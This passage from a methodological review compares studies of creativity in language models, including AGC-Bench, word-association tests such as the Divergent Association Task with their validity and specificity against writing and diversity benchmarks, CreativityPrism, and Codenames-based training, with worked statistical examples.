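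These results also do not apply directly to the 67 datasets. The rankings of 80 models on the five tasks and on the full benchmark agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.56). Ministral 8B rose from 69th on the full benchmark to third on the five tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last.

Beaty and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 when tasks agree perfectly, to measure how consistent scores were across the five tasks. Alpha was 0.64 for the 80 models and 0.42 for 201 people, which corresponds to average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. Creativity thus seems more general in models than in people, but in both groups a score on one task is a poor predictor of the score on another.

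### Validity and specificity

Schapiro and colleagues examined whether a quick word test predicts performance on benchmarks closer to real creative work. They used three writing leaderboards (Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking, EQ-Bench and Lech Mazur's), two measures of output diversity (from Infinity-Chat and NoveltyBench), LiveIdeaBench for research ideas, and Kombine for combining ideas. Models judge the outputs in EQ-Bench, Mazur's leaderboard and LiveIdeaBench, so predicting those scores means predicting which outputs model judges rate highly.

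The study defines a test's validity as its correlation with the benchmark. A high validity may only reflect general capability, because better models tend to do better on almost everything. The study therefore also calculates specificity by predicting each model's benchmark score from its general capability, subtracting the prediction from the actual score, and correlating test scores with the remainders. For example, if capability predicts a writing score of 70 and the model gets 76, the remainder is +6. A test has high specificity if models with high test scores tend to have positive remainders.

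With one measure of capability, the calculation is:

specificity = (r(test, writing) − r(test, capability) × r(writing, capability)) / √(1 − r(writing, capability)²)

Suppose writing correlates with capability at 0.87. Test A correlates at 0.76 with writing and 0.80 with capability, so its specificity is (0.76 − 0.80 × 0.87) / 0.49 = 0.13. Test B correlates at 0.66 with writing and 0.40 with capability, so its specificity is 0.63. Test A predicts writing better overall, but test B is far better at predicting the part of writing performance that a general benchmark misses.

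There is a mathematical limit on how well a test can do on both measures. If v is the test's validity and R is the correlation between the benchmark and the score predicted from capability, then:

|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

A perfectly valid test has v = 1, which leaves only √(1 − R²), because a test that matches the benchmark exactly also matches its dependence on capability. For a benchmark that correlates at 0.87 with capability, this is √(1 − 0.76) = 0.49.

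The limit is looser for slightly less valid tests. At R = 0.87, a test could in principle reach 0.86 on both measures, so low specificity in a real test is usually caused by a weakness in the test, not by this limit.

### What the word tests predict

The table gives correlations from the May 2026 version of Schapiro and colleagues' paper, which they revised in November. Validity comes first and specificity second, and an asterisk marks statistical significance. In the PACE test, a model writes chains of 20 words, each associated with the one before, and scores higher the further the chains move in meaning.

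| Benchmark | Divergent Association Task | Remote Associates Test | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, writing | 0.51* / 0.05 | 0.76* / −0.02 | 0.79* / 0.11 |
| EQ-Bench, writing | 0.71* / 0.41* | 0.57* / −0.04 | 0.73* / 0.21 |
| Mazur, writing | 0.66* / 0.49* | 0.50* / 0.07 | 0.75* / 0.14 |
| Infinity-Chat, diversity | 0.11 / 0.01 | −0.55* / 0.05 | −0.23 / 0.33 |
| NoveltyBench, diversity | −0.21 / −0.20 | −0.30 / −0.05 | −0.20 / 0.00 |
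| LiveIdeaBench, ideas | 0.22 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.32 / 0.30 |

The Remote Associates Test predicts all three writing rankings, but its specificity is close to zero on each, meaning it adds almost no predictive power after controlling for model capability. PACE has the highest validity on writing, but that validity is also no longer significant after controlling for capability.

Of the three tests, only the Divergent Association Task has significant specificity, on EQ-Bench and Mazur's leaderboard. This is surprising because random nouns score so well on it, and the result is fragile. The scores in the table average three kinds of embedding. When each kind was used alone, specificity was significant only with Sentence-BERT on EQ-Bench and only with fastText on Mazur's leaderboard.

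The control for capability also affects the result. The May version controlled for both MMLU-Pro and Chatbot Arena's overall ranking. The overall ranking correlates at 0.98 with the creative-writing ranking, partly because similar voters produce both, so controlling for it leaves very little variation in the creative-writing ranking to explain. The November version controls only for MMLU-Pro and still concludes that the Divergent Association Task is the best predictor of writing and that the Remote Associates Test mostly reflects capability.

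The samples are small because a correlation can include only models that appear in both the study and the benchmark. The November version tested 55 models, but Mazur's leaderboard shared only 20 models with the study, and the May analyses of Infinity-Chat and LiveIdeaBench had at most 21. With 21 models, the correlation of 0.11 between the Divergent Association Task and diversity on Infinity-Chat is compatible with a true value from about −0.34 to 0.52.

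The comparison with NoveltyBench used even fewer models. Scores on the cue-word version of the Divergent Association Task correlated with NoveltyBench scores at 0.63, but the correlation was not significant. It would have been significant with 11 models, so the comparison must have used ten at most. In May, Schapiro and colleagues called the cue-word version the best predictor of output diversity. In November, they reported that no test predicted it significantly. The later description is fairer to the data, though these samples could not rule out a moderate link.

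### High scores from a few repeated words

Repeated words in the Divergent Association Task, such as GPT-5.4's "quasar", give clearer evidence that a high score and variety are different things. These are the results from 40 lists for each model at the lowest temperature:

| Model | Rank among 55 | Most repeated word | Different words out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | "quasar", in 39 lists | 98 |
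| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | "justice", in 40 lists | 131 |
| Command R+ | 14 | "galaxy", in 7 lists | 351 |

Each of GPT-5.4's lists looks inventive on its own, such as one that includes "quasar", "moss", "verdict" and "glacier". But someone who reads several lists will notice the same words recurring. Doubling the temperature did not reduce the repetition, and "quasar" appeared in all 40 lists at that setting. Command R+ scored well with less repetition.

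Schapiro and colleagues use "point creativity" for the ability to produce one response that connects distant ideas, and "distributional creativity" for the ability to keep producing different responses. They call the gap between the two "jagged creativity".

Training models to follow instructions seems to widen this gap. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words fell from 296 to 97. After tuning, Mistral 7B used only 15 different words, down from 351, and put "apple" in every list.

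The loss of variety is better supported than the rise in scores because it occurred in all five models. The rise came largely from Gemma 2 9B, which gained 12.4 points, while Qwen2.5 7B's score fell. The base models also received the task as a text to complete instead of a request, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

### A test for scientific ideas that disappeared

None of the existing tests significantly predicted LiveIdeaBench scores in the main May analysis, so Schapiro and colleagues designed a new one. The Divergent Remote Association Test gives a model four unrelated words, such as "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology". The model must name ten nouns that differ from one another but could each apply metaphorically to all four; "river", "symphony" and "skeleton" are good answers. A program discards words that are not close enough to any of the four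 and measures the distances between the rest.

The May version reported a validity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.52 on research ideas, both significant, and called the test the first to predict such ideas. The November version's main text omits this claim.

There was already reason for doubt in May. Validity was 0.18 with two given words, 0.41 with three and 0.57 with four, but it fell to 0.24 when the four words came from a general vocabulary instead of a scientific one. The researchers compared these designs on the same small group of models that they used to report the result. Picking the best design this way tends to exaggerate how well it will work on new models.

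### Weaker links in CreativityPrism

CreativityPrism seems to contradict AGC-Bench. Hou and colleagues scored 17 models on 17 measures from eight tasks and correlated all 136 pairs of measures. The average correlation was 0.494 within a domain and 0.341 across domains. They conclude that doing well in one domain rarely carries over to another.

Much of the disagreement arises because Hou and colleagues correlated single measures, while Beaty and colleagues correlated averages over whole domains. If each domain had 11 measures with the correlations found in CreativityPrism (0.494 within domains and 0.341 between them), the domain averages would correlate at (11 × 0.341) / (1 + 10 × 0.494) = 0.63. Six such domains would give a main factor that explained 69% of the variance, which is less than AGC-Bench's 81.5% but much more than unrelated skills would produce.

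The gap between 0.494 and 0.341 also comes partly from shared tasks. The average within domains includes pairs of measures that score the same answers, such as the three from the Torrance-style questions, which all correlated at 0.84 or higher.

Measures of novelty agreed least. The surprise of short stories correlated at −0.25 with the share of new techniques in computer programs. Hou and colleagues point out that novelty is always relative to something, such as text on the web or human solutions, and that each task uses a different comparison. They consider the low correlations a strength of their benchmark because no single measure covers every kind of novelty.

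That is reasonable for the stories. But the programming measure, unlike the mathematics one, also gives credit for solutions that don't work, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Capability also matters less for divergent thinking than for logical reasoning or creative writing. The largest models beat the smaller open ones by only 0.07 points on divergent thinking, compared with 0.24 on logical reasoning and 0.18 on creative writing. Mistral 7B scored 0.679 on divergent thinking, just behind GPT-4.1 mini's 0.697, but only 0.316 on writing, where GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.504.

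### Whether the two larger studies conflict

The results of AGC-Bench and the word-test study are compatible because the two studies correlated different things. Beaty and colleagues correlated broad averages with one another, while Schapiro and colleagues correlated individual tests with individual benchmarks and then removed the effect of capability. Before that adjustment, most of the word tests correlated with writing at 0.5 or more, which also suggests a general factor.

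The two studies differ mainly in the outcomes they chose. Schapiro and colleagues found the clearest split in how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, which none of AGC-Bench's six domains measures. Diversity on Infinity-Chat correlated at −0.67 with overall Chatbot Arena ratings, so higher-rated models tended to repeat themselves more. If AGC-Bench added output diversity as a seventh domain, that domain would probably load weakly or negatively on the single creativity factor, and the claim that one factor underlies creativity would need qualifying.

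Neither study settles how much of the factor is specific to creativity. This may not matter to a developer choosing between two models for creative writing, since a model that writes well is useful whatever the reason. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method made a model more creative or just better in general.

### Training on word association

Correlations cannot show whether improving one creative skill would improve others, but a training experiment can. After training their three Qwen3 models on Codenames, Deshpande and colleagues tested them on stories, metaphors, jokes and practical problems. The reward for a clue depended on a second model's guesses:

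(targets guessed / all targets) − (non-targets guessed / all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses)

If the guesser finds three of four targets and wrongly picks one of five other words, the reward is 0.75 − 0.20 − 0 = 0.55.

The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved on a range of tasks very different from Codenames, which is some evidence of transfer. But most of the gains were small. For example, its creativity score on EQ-Bench rose from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100. The percentages on the Remote Associates Test are consistent with a set of 271 items, in which case the model would have gotten just two more right.

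It is also unclear whether practice at association caused the gains. Training made the models reason longer, and Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the word game from that of the training method. Longer reasoning also had drawbacks. On Connections puzzles, which resemble Codenames more than most of the other tasks do, the 8B model put a word in two groups, which the rules forbid, 17 times after training and seven times before. With reasoning switched off, the trained and untrained versions solved the same share of puzzles.

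The two smaller models gained more in mathematics and science than in creativity, and their answers became less varied. When the smallest model wrote 100 lists for the Divergent Association Task, the 1,000 words in them included 201 different words before training and 101 afterwards.
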